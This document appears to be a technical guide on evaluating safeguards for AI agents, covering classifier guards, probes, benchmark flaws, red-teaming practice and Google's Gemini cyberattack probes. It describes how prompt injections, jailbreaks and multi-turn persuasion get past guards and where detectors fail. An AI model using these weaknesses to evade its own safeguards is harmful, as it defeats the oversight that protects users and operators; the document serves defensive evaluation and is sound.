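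A team with a closed model can also use an SAE this way. Smith and colleagues point out that the faults are in the data, so an SAE for a different, open-weight model can reveal them. The retailer could run its labelled replies through a small open model, look for SAE features that separate good replies from bad ones only by accident, and fix the examples before training any detector, including a classifier guard.

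Whole conversations are harder to inspect because an SAE produces features for every token, and even a short transcript can yield thousands of them. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026, *Circuits Updates*) trained an SAE on activations averaged over a complete turn. A language model judge preferred the resulting turn-level features as a full description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. They were worse for identifying one turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for single-token features. An engineer asking what a batch of failed chats has in common would probably want the turn-level features.

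The work on massive activations matters more here than for detectors. Some researchers rank features by how much worse the model gets when they remove each one. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the top 50 features by this ranking had no match when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. An engineer could easily base an explanation on features that exist in only one training run. Leaving out the few features that point partly along the dominant direction largely solves this problem without retraining. Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues ranked features by how much they differed between two labelled groups, so this problem doesn't undermine their discoveries, which they also confirmed in the data.

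### The levels these results support

Linear probes are at level 4 for ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, for the kinds of prompt found in public datasets. Smith and colleagues showed this ability on a Gemma model, and Fomin showed it separately on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and released his code. His probes also outperformed several text-only detectors on some kinds of attack, which meets the level 3 requirement for a baseline.

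As a detector, an SAE probe is at level 2. It often works reasonably well, but level 3 requires it to beat simple baselines such as logistic regression on the same activations. A team that has the activations and labels for an SAE probe would usually get a better detector by leaving the SAE out. Goodfire's contrary result for Rakuten is a good reason to try both on a new task, but a result from one system doesn't outweigh results from 113 datasets in a general assessment.

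Using SAEs to find faults in labelled data reaches level 3, on a generous reading. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, a single SAE feature was more accurate than logistic regression, though the two were about equal over the whole test set. Level 4 would require a comparison with plain methods that others had replicated on other models. A low level is acceptable for this use because an engineer checks every suspected fault by looking at the data, and a false lead wastes only a few minutes.

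Benchmarks of this kind can't support a claim above level 4, since level 5 requires data that resembles the intended use. Fomin's results show how much scores can vary between data sources, and none of his sources is a retailer's support chat. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the probe.

Benchmark comparisons are also limited by their usual measure, AUROC, which ignores the decision threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests of model updates, a check based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which a probe's false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check that estimated the rate from stored harmless prompts caught 91.8%.

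None of these experiments raises the retailer's own claim, because nobody in them trained a probe to recognise an improper promise of a refund.

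## Benchmark tests of classifier guards

The retailer can use a classifier guard even if its model is closed. Developers publish scores for their guards, some above 90%, and usually measure them on public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. A guard may do much worse in the retailer's chat if the messages are unlike any in its training data, its developers trained it on the test data, the retailer cares about a different kind of violation, or customers write in another language or about another subject.

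### Guards available in late 2026

*TRACE* (August 2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, compares downloadable guards, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of practical trade-offs, also covers IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and general models such as GPT-5.4. Most of the guards date from 2025 and only YuFeng-XGuard from 2026, so developers replace guards much less often than the models those guards check.

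For the retailer, the most useful detail in *TRACE* is whether a guard accepts categories that a team defines itself. Gpt-oss-safeguard, the Nemotron guard and YuFeng-XGuard accept custom categories, while Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard apply only their developers' categories. Llama Guard 3, for example, uses 14 hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons, ranging from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter. None covers a promise that breaks a returns policy, so the guard would correctly label such a promise as safe under its own policy. Its published score is therefore irrelevant to the retailer's claim.

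The retailer therefore needs a guard that takes its policy as input. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark for such guards. Most of the results below come from guards with fixed categories. A guard that uses the retailer's policy can avoid the mismatch over what counts as a violation, but it can still have the other three problems.

### Unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guards from seven organisations. It used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research.

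The study's most prominent figure, a drop of 57.2%, refers to one guard, Qwen3Guard-8B. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, which is a fall of 57.2 percentage points, or about 63% of the original accuracy. Unlike recall, accuracy also counts the harmless prompts that a guard correctly lets through.

About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through will therefore score higher on the public set than on the new one, even if it recognises harm equally well in both. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how far each guard's accuracy would have fallen from this change in the mix alone, assuming that its accuracy on harmful prompts, and on harmless ones, stayed at its average for the whole test. Young gives the comparison for nine of the ten guards.

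| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Drop (points) | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 16 |
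| Nemotron guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the mix of prompts explains nearly the whole drop, so the result is weak evidence of how the guard handles unfamiliar prompts. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the mix explains only about 3 of the 57 points. Young's counts imply that this guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones.

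Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may be a better choice where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy fell least. But Granite Guardian classified only half of the new prompts correctly. A program that flagged every message would have classified 93% of them correctly, so accuracy on this set is a poor way to choose a guard.

The new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and its prompts reflect the kinds of attack Young expected to succeed. Some of the misses are also debatable. In one, a person claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into the company's vendor database. The request is suspicious, but it isn't obvious that a guard trained on categories such as violence and hate should flag it.

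Young also can't tell whether the guards found the new prompts harder or had seen the public ones in training.

### Test data seen in training

Outsiders can rarely check what a guard was trained on. According to *TRACE*, Qwen3Guard's developers used 1.19 million examples, all from in-house data. Occasionally, outsiders can see that training and test data overlap. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists a public collection of labelled jailbreaks among the detector's training data, and Young's public prompts include items from the same collection. Young didn't test this detector, but anyone who ran it on those prompts would partly be testing it on its own training data.

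Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report what looks like a dramatic case with the same detector. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 messages written by a language model and 0.000 on 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues conclude that the detector had memorised public attacks like those in the first set and could not recognise anything else.

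However, the second test did not match the detector's purpose. Protect AI built it to find English prompt injections, which are instructions that try to override an application's own, and states that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The harmful half of JailbreakBench consists of plain requests for harmful material, such as a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The detector flagged none of these requests and 1% of the harmless half, which is roughly what a good injection detector should do.

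The rest of the evidence for memorisation is weak. Neves and colleagues assert the overlap with the training data but don't measure it, and a perfect result on 50 messages is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. The detector's F1 of zero also can't be its best score across all thresholds, although the comparison presents it that way. Flagging everything in a set that is half harmful gives an F1 of 0.67. Neves and colleagues' own detector, GuardNet, scored only 0.71 and wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

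Protect AI's own figures are better evidence of how much higher a detector scores on familiar data. Accuracy was 99.93% on the evaluation data and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. Recall hardly changed, so almost all of the loss came from false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless prompts from the new datasets, compared with less than 0.1% of those in the evaluation data.

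### A different kind of violation

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran Llama Guard 3 8B on two small sets of actions that an AI agent might take. The first was a curated set of 60 labelled tool calls, including destructive ones. The second consisted of 35 injected instructions and 97 ordinary user requests from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email.

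On the curated set, the guard flagged 85% of violations and 9% of acceptable actions. On AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of injected instructions and 10% of users' requests. The false-positive rates are too close for a looser threshold to explain the gap in detection. But with only 35 injections, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% runs from about 37% to 71%.

Meta designed Llama Guard 3 for a different task. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes it as aligned to the MLCommons hazards and optimised for search and code-interpreter calls, but AgentDojo's agents also handle email and bank payments. For injections, Meta offers a separate model, Prompt Guard 2, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says detects prompt injections and jailbreaks. A team that wants protection against both the MLCommons hazards and injections has to run both models.

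Ray's AgentDojo test showed the guard only the instruction, so even a guard built for injections would have struggled. An attacker's request to transfer money can read exactly like a customer's. To test whether knowing the source makes a difference, Ray had LLM judges rate the risk of 123 actions twice, once with the instruction attributed to the user and once to an untrusted document. A judge with seven billion parameters rated the untrusted version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A judge with three billion did so in 15 and scored both versions the same in the other 108. The retailer's guard would have the same problem as the AgentDojo guard if it saw only "refund this order".

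Scores on a fixed list can also poorly predict how a guard performs in a working agent, which may try something else after the guard blocks it. Ray ran three LLM judges inside a live agent. Gemma-2-9B had distinguished AgentDojo's injections from ordinary requests fairly well (AUROC 0.81), but it did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried. At one threshold, it blocked 35% of the agent's calls in banking tasks. The three-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 in 949 runs to 4 by blocking 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

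### Languages and subjects

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) wrote 440 requests for articles spreading false claims, translated them into eight languages and filled in names from 195 countries. They ran three versions of Llama Guard on all 669,280 prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the English prompts, 37.8% of the French, 50.3% of the Urdu and 9.1% of the Igbo. The requests were the same in every language, so the gap between English and Igbo is probably due to the language.

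Meta never claimed that the guard works in Igbo. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists the eight languages that Llama Guard 3 was trained to moderate, and the study tested only two of them, English and French. The guard flagged more prompts in Urdu, which isn't on the list, than in French, so the list is an imperfect guide to its performance. But Khan and colleagues tested no harmless requests, so the guard may simply flag more Urdu text of every kind.

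The figure for English is low mainly because many of the requests fit none of the categories in the guard's policy. One such request was for an article claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration. Llama Guard 2, which had no category for defamation, flagged only 6.1% of the English prompts.

A classifier can also flag legitimate questions when the subject is unfamiliar. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) collected Chinese questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime. Laya, a general model for choosing between options, flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions before any training for the task, a false-positive rate of 35.7%. Another general model flagged 215. Laya's result is a reason for caution about using a general model without further training, but it is little evidence about purpose-built safety guards.

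After Chen trained Laya on labelled questions of this kind, it flagged only 1 of the 238 and missed 6 of 369 real violations, down from 57. But its accuracy on a broader Chinese safety benchmark fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, partly because it got worse at recognising offensive language. Mixing 458 general examples into the training raised accuracy on that benchmark to 65.1%. The training took less than a minute on a specialised chip. The labelling took much more work, because two people labelled each of 3,663 items and a third settled their disagreements.

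The retailer could easily have the same problem, because honest customers write about fraud, stolen parcels and disputed card payments. Its test set should include many messages like these.

### Delay and cost

A guard can check every message only if customers don't notice the wait. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) timed guards on a single H100, a powerful data-centre processor, with each verdict limited to two tokens. The median delay was 22 milliseconds for WildGuard and 28 for Llama Guard 4, and 99% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts arrived within 61 milliseconds. These delays are too short to notice in a chat, but Chen estimates 200 to 600 milliseconds for guards of this type. Delay depends on the hardware and the lengths of the text and output, so a team has to measure it on its own system.

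Explanations take much longer to generate than verdicts. When Avinash and colleagues set up their company's guard to explain its decisions, it produced a verdict on a text in a median of 65 milliseconds but needed about 650 to finish the explanation. Software can act on the verdict immediately and store the explanation for later. This isn't possible with policy-reading guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which generate their reasoning before the verdict.

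Teams without a data-centre processor have other options. GuardNet takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but its false-positive rate on JailbreakBench is too high for most uses. Chen's system sends only uncertain cases to the larger model. In a live test, a fast classifier handled 123 of 130 questions on its own, and the average delay was 42 milliseconds.

Small detectors may also read only a short stretch of text. Meta's *Prompt Guard* reads 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the parts in parallel. This keeps the delay low, but no single part contains the whole conversation, so a customer who bargains for an hour might never write a passage that looks suspicious by itself.

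The direct cost is small. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* lists a price of $0.484 per million input tokens. If the retailer checks 100,000 replies a month at 1,000 input tokens each, it will pay about $48 a month. Paying staff to read the flagged replies will cost far more.

### Questions to ask of a published score

1. Which measure is it, and what false-positive rate goes with it?
2. Who wrote the test items, and could the guard's developers have trained on them?
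3. Does the test define a violation as the team does, and did the developers build the guard to find it?
4. Which languages and subjects did the test cover, and did it include harmless messages that sound alarming?
5. How many violations and how many acceptable items did it contain?
6. How long did a verdict take, on what hardware and for texts of what length?

Asking the first question alone would expose some poor results. In the test by Avinash and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 90.6% on toxic text, but a guard that passed everything would have scored 92.6%, because only 446 of the 6,007 texts were toxic. The second question is also worth asking here, because the result comes from a competitor that trained its own guard on labels made in the same way as the test's.

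Small test sets are a problem in companies' own evaluations as well as in research. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the guardrail of an email-automation system on 29 labelled cases. Even a perfect result on 29 cases would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%.

A published score can support level 3 if the benchmark's answers are good and the guard beat a simple baseline, and level 4 if somebody other than the developer has also obtained a similar result. On a generous reading, Qwen3Guard-8B, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 reach level 4 for flagging openly harmful requests in English. This reading is generous because Young compared the guards only with each other, not with a simple baseline such as a keyword list. The results on Young's new prompts are evidence against any claim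 of high recall for harmful requests in professional language.

As with probes, a score on a public benchmark can't raise a claim above level 4. The retailer's own claim is at level 2, based on the engineers' first check of 100 replies. To raise it, the engineers have to label more replies from their own support chats and test the guard on them, which they can do with a downloaded guard before they commit to it.

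## Red-teaming and what its results establish

The engineers can use old chats to see how a guard handles messages that customers have already sent. In red-teaming, people look for messages that would defeat the guard, and the readiness scale requires this before a claim about attackers can rise above level 5.

Teams use red-teaming both to find faults and to show that few remain. One reproducible example is enough to establish a fault, but showing that few remain, or that one agent has fewer than another, requires measurement. Testers who are good at finding faults can still produce meaningless fault rates, so the two uses need separate readiness levels.

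### Finding faults

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which by October 2024 had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Some products were standalone models, typically hosted in the cloud. Others, such as assistants, plug-ins and features of larger applications, connected a model to other software. The team looked for security faults, such as leaks of private data, and for harmful content.

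Most of the team's eight lessons apply to outside teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the harm that would matter in a particular use and work backwards to how somebody could cause it. The retailer's testers would start from an improper promise rather than a catalogue of known jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attempts often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which usually require full access to the model, so a team with black-box access is at less of a disadvantage than it might expect.

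The weakness may also lie outside the model. In one operation, the team found a well-known type of security flaw in an outdated component of a video-processing application. An ordinary security tester might also have found it. In other operations, testers play users with no bad intentions. Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada about a fare, was such a user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user like this gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it.

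The team built a free toolkit, PyRIT, to make more attempts than people could by hand and to estimate how often a failure recurs. People still decide which risks to test, and they judge replies in specialised fields such as medicine. The last lesson is that the work never ends, and the team recommends repeated rounds of testing and fixing, which make attacks harder but not impossible.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark uses a common set of prompts, which makes models easy to compare, but it covers only the kinds of harm its developers had in mind, and a new capability can bring others. The risk also depends on the product, since a mistake by a creative-writing assistant matters less than one by the same model summarising patients' records. Red-teaming takes much more human effort, but testers can fit it to the product and explore unfamiliar harms.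 Their findings can then go into a new benchmark. The retailer could do this by saving every message that produced an improper promise and re-running the set after each update.

Microsoft wrote this account of its own team and didn't report how many faults the team found, how many it missed or how many hours the work took. The case studies are still good evidence that red-teaming finds faults in real products, because reproducing a fault proves it exists. They support level 5 for an outside team but shouldn't take the claim higher, because level 6 requires measured costs and the evidence comes from a company with specialist staff.

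### How counting rules change a rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. It sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two rates estimate. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its quantity.

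Chouldechova and colleagues found that red-teaming studies make invalid comparisons when they count successes in different ways. They explain this with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors who call the new treatment better are making a claim about future patients and assuming that three-year survival is the right measure. Nobody would accept the claim if the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one, however many patients took part.

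Suppose that each attempt to get an improper promise from the retailer's agent has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. If the testers count single attempts, the success rate is 10%. If they make ten attempts at each goal and count the goal as reached when any of them works, the rate is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The agent is exactly as safe as before.

In one published comparison, a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the new jailbreak and kept the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with the older one. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

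Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 undisguised requests from another study and put each one to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, 50 times at a setting that makes responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged successful. The original study had reported 31% for one response per request and 88% for its best jailbreak, which also had about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added little to what plain repetition achieves.

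Readers can't calculate the share of goals reached from the average success rate per attempt alone. Suppose testers pursue ten goals and 10% of all attempts succeed. If every goal has a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts at each will reach about 65% of the goals. If one goal always succeeds and the other nine never do, ten attempts at each will still reach only 10%. Testers therefore have to report results for each goal. Both rates can be useful to the retailer, because most customers ask once but a customer who bargains for an hour gets many attempts.

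### How judges distort comparisons

Two studies can use the same counting rule and still measure the wrong thing. For example, some supposedly harmful requests are harmless, and a model that answers them hasn't failed. The set of 160 included ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

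Judges also make mistakes. If a is the true success rate, then on average

reported rate = recall × a + false-positive rate × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The table includes the judge's recall and false-positive rate, which follow from their other figures.

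| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's recall | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would choose System A for no good reason. Even if the true rate were 1% for both systems, the same judge error rates would produce reported rates of about 17% and 31%.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

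*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on 2,746 responses to attacks, half of which people had rated harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. These were difficult cases, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The judges would probably be more accurate across all responses. But reported success rates are based on flagged responses, so errors among them matter a great deal. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

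Two judges can also agree often by chance. If each randomly labels 95% of responses as failures, they will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. In *AdversaBench* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system with three judges, the judges sometimes had high agreement but a kappa close to zero.

### What practitioners say about judging

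Red-teaming practitioners know about some of these problems. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about research than about how companies test their products.

One participant said that good judge models are expensive, whether a team pays a supplier or runs the model itself. This participant also complained that judges get too little scrutiny, and wanted people to test them on the task before relying on them. Another found that a judge could give the same prompt different scores at different times. A third participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its research involved harmful content, so an outside team should check its supplier's terms before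 it starts testing.

The participants had no settled method for deciding what counts as a success. Some model responses began with a refusal but then gave harmful information, while others complied with a dangerous request but gave useless instructions. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from a standard benchmark because he disagreed with their labels. Only eight participants had people check any results, and most described no criteria for choosing those people. Nineteen of the 22 participants studied single messages rather than conversations, so their methods would miss a customer who gradually persuades an agent to give a discount.

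### Open tools and hired testers

An outside team can get red-teaming software for free. PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak and Promptfoo can all send many test messages to a system and score the replies, but using them takes skill. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), users have to know which attacks suit their system and how to combine PyRIT's components. Garak users configure it and run it from a command line, while Promptfoo users define their tests in configuration files.

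These tools' scores also need checking. For *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT and two other tools against four models and labelled more than 1,000 of the responses by hand. The tools covered different kinds of attack, and garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was as high as 37%. Tools that used a language model as the judge were more reliable than those that mainly searched for fixed words or patterns. Developers have updated all these tools since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but a team can still check its own results by labelling a sample by hand.

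When an automated tool finds nothing, the agent may have resisted the attacks or the tool may have attacked poorly. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing the tools themselves, with 46 scenarios in ten real applications. In each scenario, a separate program checks the application's records for a forbidden result, regardless of what the tool reports. In one scenario, which is close to the retailer's situation, the program looks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that didn't authorise any refunds. Like the retailer's own payment check, this program wouldn't catch an improper promise.

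Zhou and colleagues have so far published two trials, both with Promptfoo. In one, Promptfoo sent a coding agent ten messages and failed to get a secret credential. In the other, it got confidential figures from an office assistant with the fifth and last message it was allowed. With a limit of four messages, that trial would have ended without a leak.

Companies can also hire testers, but Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a supplier can test a system's real behaviour or only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists good signs and warning signs for buyers in its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, which covers both simple chatbots and agents that use tools.

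The buyer's choice of tools also limits what the testers can find. CSET's *AI red teaming design threat models and tools* gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help them test the building, but could make employees suspicious if the testers are trying to talk their way in. Similarly, a supplier that sends only single messages can't tell the retailer much about long conversations.

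### Whether two teams find the same faults

No published experiment appears to have compared the faults that separate human teams find in the same AI system. Related evidence suggests that two such teams would find different faults. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of published exercises, concludes that a team's composition and resources can bias which risks it investigates and what it finds.

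The instructions that testers receive also matter. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which instructions vary, including their length and whether they give examples or define harm. They then had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises to cover three areas of harm, each at three levels of detail. The same automated attacker followed all 45 versions against five models, producing 20,812 usable results.

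Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the original instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change in the model under attack (1.31).

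The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence because they come from only five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The result for area of harm is more convincing because the researchers varied the area deliberately. However, the attackers were programs, and the study compared success rates rather than lists of faults. The study still gives the retailer a good reason to ask what the testers were looking for before taking comfort from a low success rate.

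Repeated runs of the same test can give different results. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), researchers used language models to make 400 attempts to break into the same vulnerable target. One model, Gemini Flash-Lite, succeeded fully in 85% of its runs. If those runs were independent, two of them would give different results about a quarter of the time.

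Benchmark scores can also depend on how the test is run. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US gave one model the same school mathematics problems and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. After sharing code and logs, they found that their programs extracted the answers differently and set different limits on the model's working. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. Two red teams would have many more such choices to reconcile.

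The retailer could run a small version of the missing experiment on its own agent. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, another team finds ten without seeing the first team's notes, and six faults appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If its ten faults are also half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults, but a small overlap would still suggest that neither list is close to complete.

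### What a red-team report must state

As a way of showing that few faults remain, red-teaming is at level 2. Kaur's formula needs a campaign's success rates against unsafe and acceptable systems, and the published attempts to measure how well testing tools work are still small. A red-team report can nevertheless support a rating for a particular guard or probe if it gives enough detail. Feffer and colleagues want testers to disclose their instructions, and Chouldechova and colleagues want them to define what they are measuring. Together with the rules of the readiness scale, this advice suggests that a report should state:

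1. The exact claim under test, the date, and the versions of the model, its instructions and its safeguards.
2. The testers' expertise, tools, time and access, and whether they could study the safeguard and adapt to it.
3. The instructions they received, or at least the scope, examples and definitions of harm if the full text is too sensitive to share.
4. The goals, the number of attempts at each, the rule for counting a success and the result for each goal.
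5. The judge's error rates on this system's replies, measured against human labels.
6. The number of attempts that never reached the system or ended in a technical fault, separate from the attacks that failed.
7. How often the same campaign succeeded against a version that the team knew to be unsafe.
8. Every successful attack, what the team changed in response and the result of the re-test.

A report that lists only successful attacks still helps engineers fix the weaknesses those attacks exposed. But if the report omits whether the testers could adapt to the safeguard, a claim that the safeguard resists determined attackers stays at level 5, however many attempts failed.

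## Reports from systems in use

A safeguard in daily use has to handle customer messages that testers didn't think to try, and a company that keeps good records can find out how often the safeguard fails. Google, Rakuten and Uber have each put a safeguard into service and published an account of it. Google's detects requests for help with cyberattacks, Rakuten's finds personal details in messages, and Uber's rejects requests that fall outside an agent's job. In all three cases, the people who built the safeguard also measured how well it works.

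### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to flag prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with a cyberattack. These prompts are hard to distinguish from harmless ones because engineers defending a company ask many of the same questions as attackers. The training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks. Most teams outside frontier laboratories could collect that many examples, but few have such experts on staff.

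The team left long inputs out of the training set because they take a lot of compute to process. But Gemini's users can paste in whole codebases, and the long harmless inputs in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Averaging fails badly at this length because a harmful request of 50 tokens in an input of 900,000 is only one token in 18,000, so even very high scores on all 50 tokens barely raise the average.

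Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this, because harmless tokens can't lower a maximum. The three-token toy reply from the explanation of linear probes has a highest token score of 2.5 however many zeros follow it. But a harmless input of 900,000 tokens gives the probe 900,000 chances to score a token too high by accident. As a compromise, the team selected a probe that averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned are informative, and then takes the highest average. With unweighted windows of three tokens, the toy reply's highest average stays at 1.5 however long the reply becomes, so the probe would flag it at a threshold of 1.

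| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, maximum over windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
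| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole input and missed most long attacks. Results for single-token maximums depended heavily on training. The version in the table flagged 44% of long harmless inputs, while another version, trained with windows, flagged 1.9% but gave less stable results across training runs. An attention probe trained on long inputs missed 1.3% of long attacks, at 22 times the training cost.

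The linear probe may be weaker here than necessary. On public datasets of short texts, the team's training set-up gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.81, whereas logistic regression had reached 0.94 in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues think this is because they had tuned the set-up for larger probes. The best new designs reached about 0.975 on the same datasets. A team that checks only short messages may therefore lose little by starting with logistic regression. To improve on that, it should try other ways of combining tokens before repeating the training with different random starts, because changing the design reduced errors much more.

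The main concern for the retailer is that the selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, roughly twice the share that the prompted model missed. The team accepted some of these misses when it set the threshold. It treated a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare in Gemini's traffic. An earlier rule treated a false alarm as 50 times as bad. Under that rule, the same design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 39% of multi-turn attacks. A retailer that copied the probe would still have to choose its own threshold.

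Attackers who adapt to a safeguard remain a problem for probes and prompted models alike.

Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Every error rate in the table comes from test sets, and Kramár and colleagues report none from live traffic. Evidence from a frontier laboratory can support level 6 at most for an outside team. Even without that cap, a claim that includes error rates would need results from live traffic to reach level 7.

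### Asking a language model only when the probe is unsure

A probe and a language model make partly different mistakes, so a team can use both in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt, and the team sets two thresholds. The software passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. The language model classifies the prompts in between.

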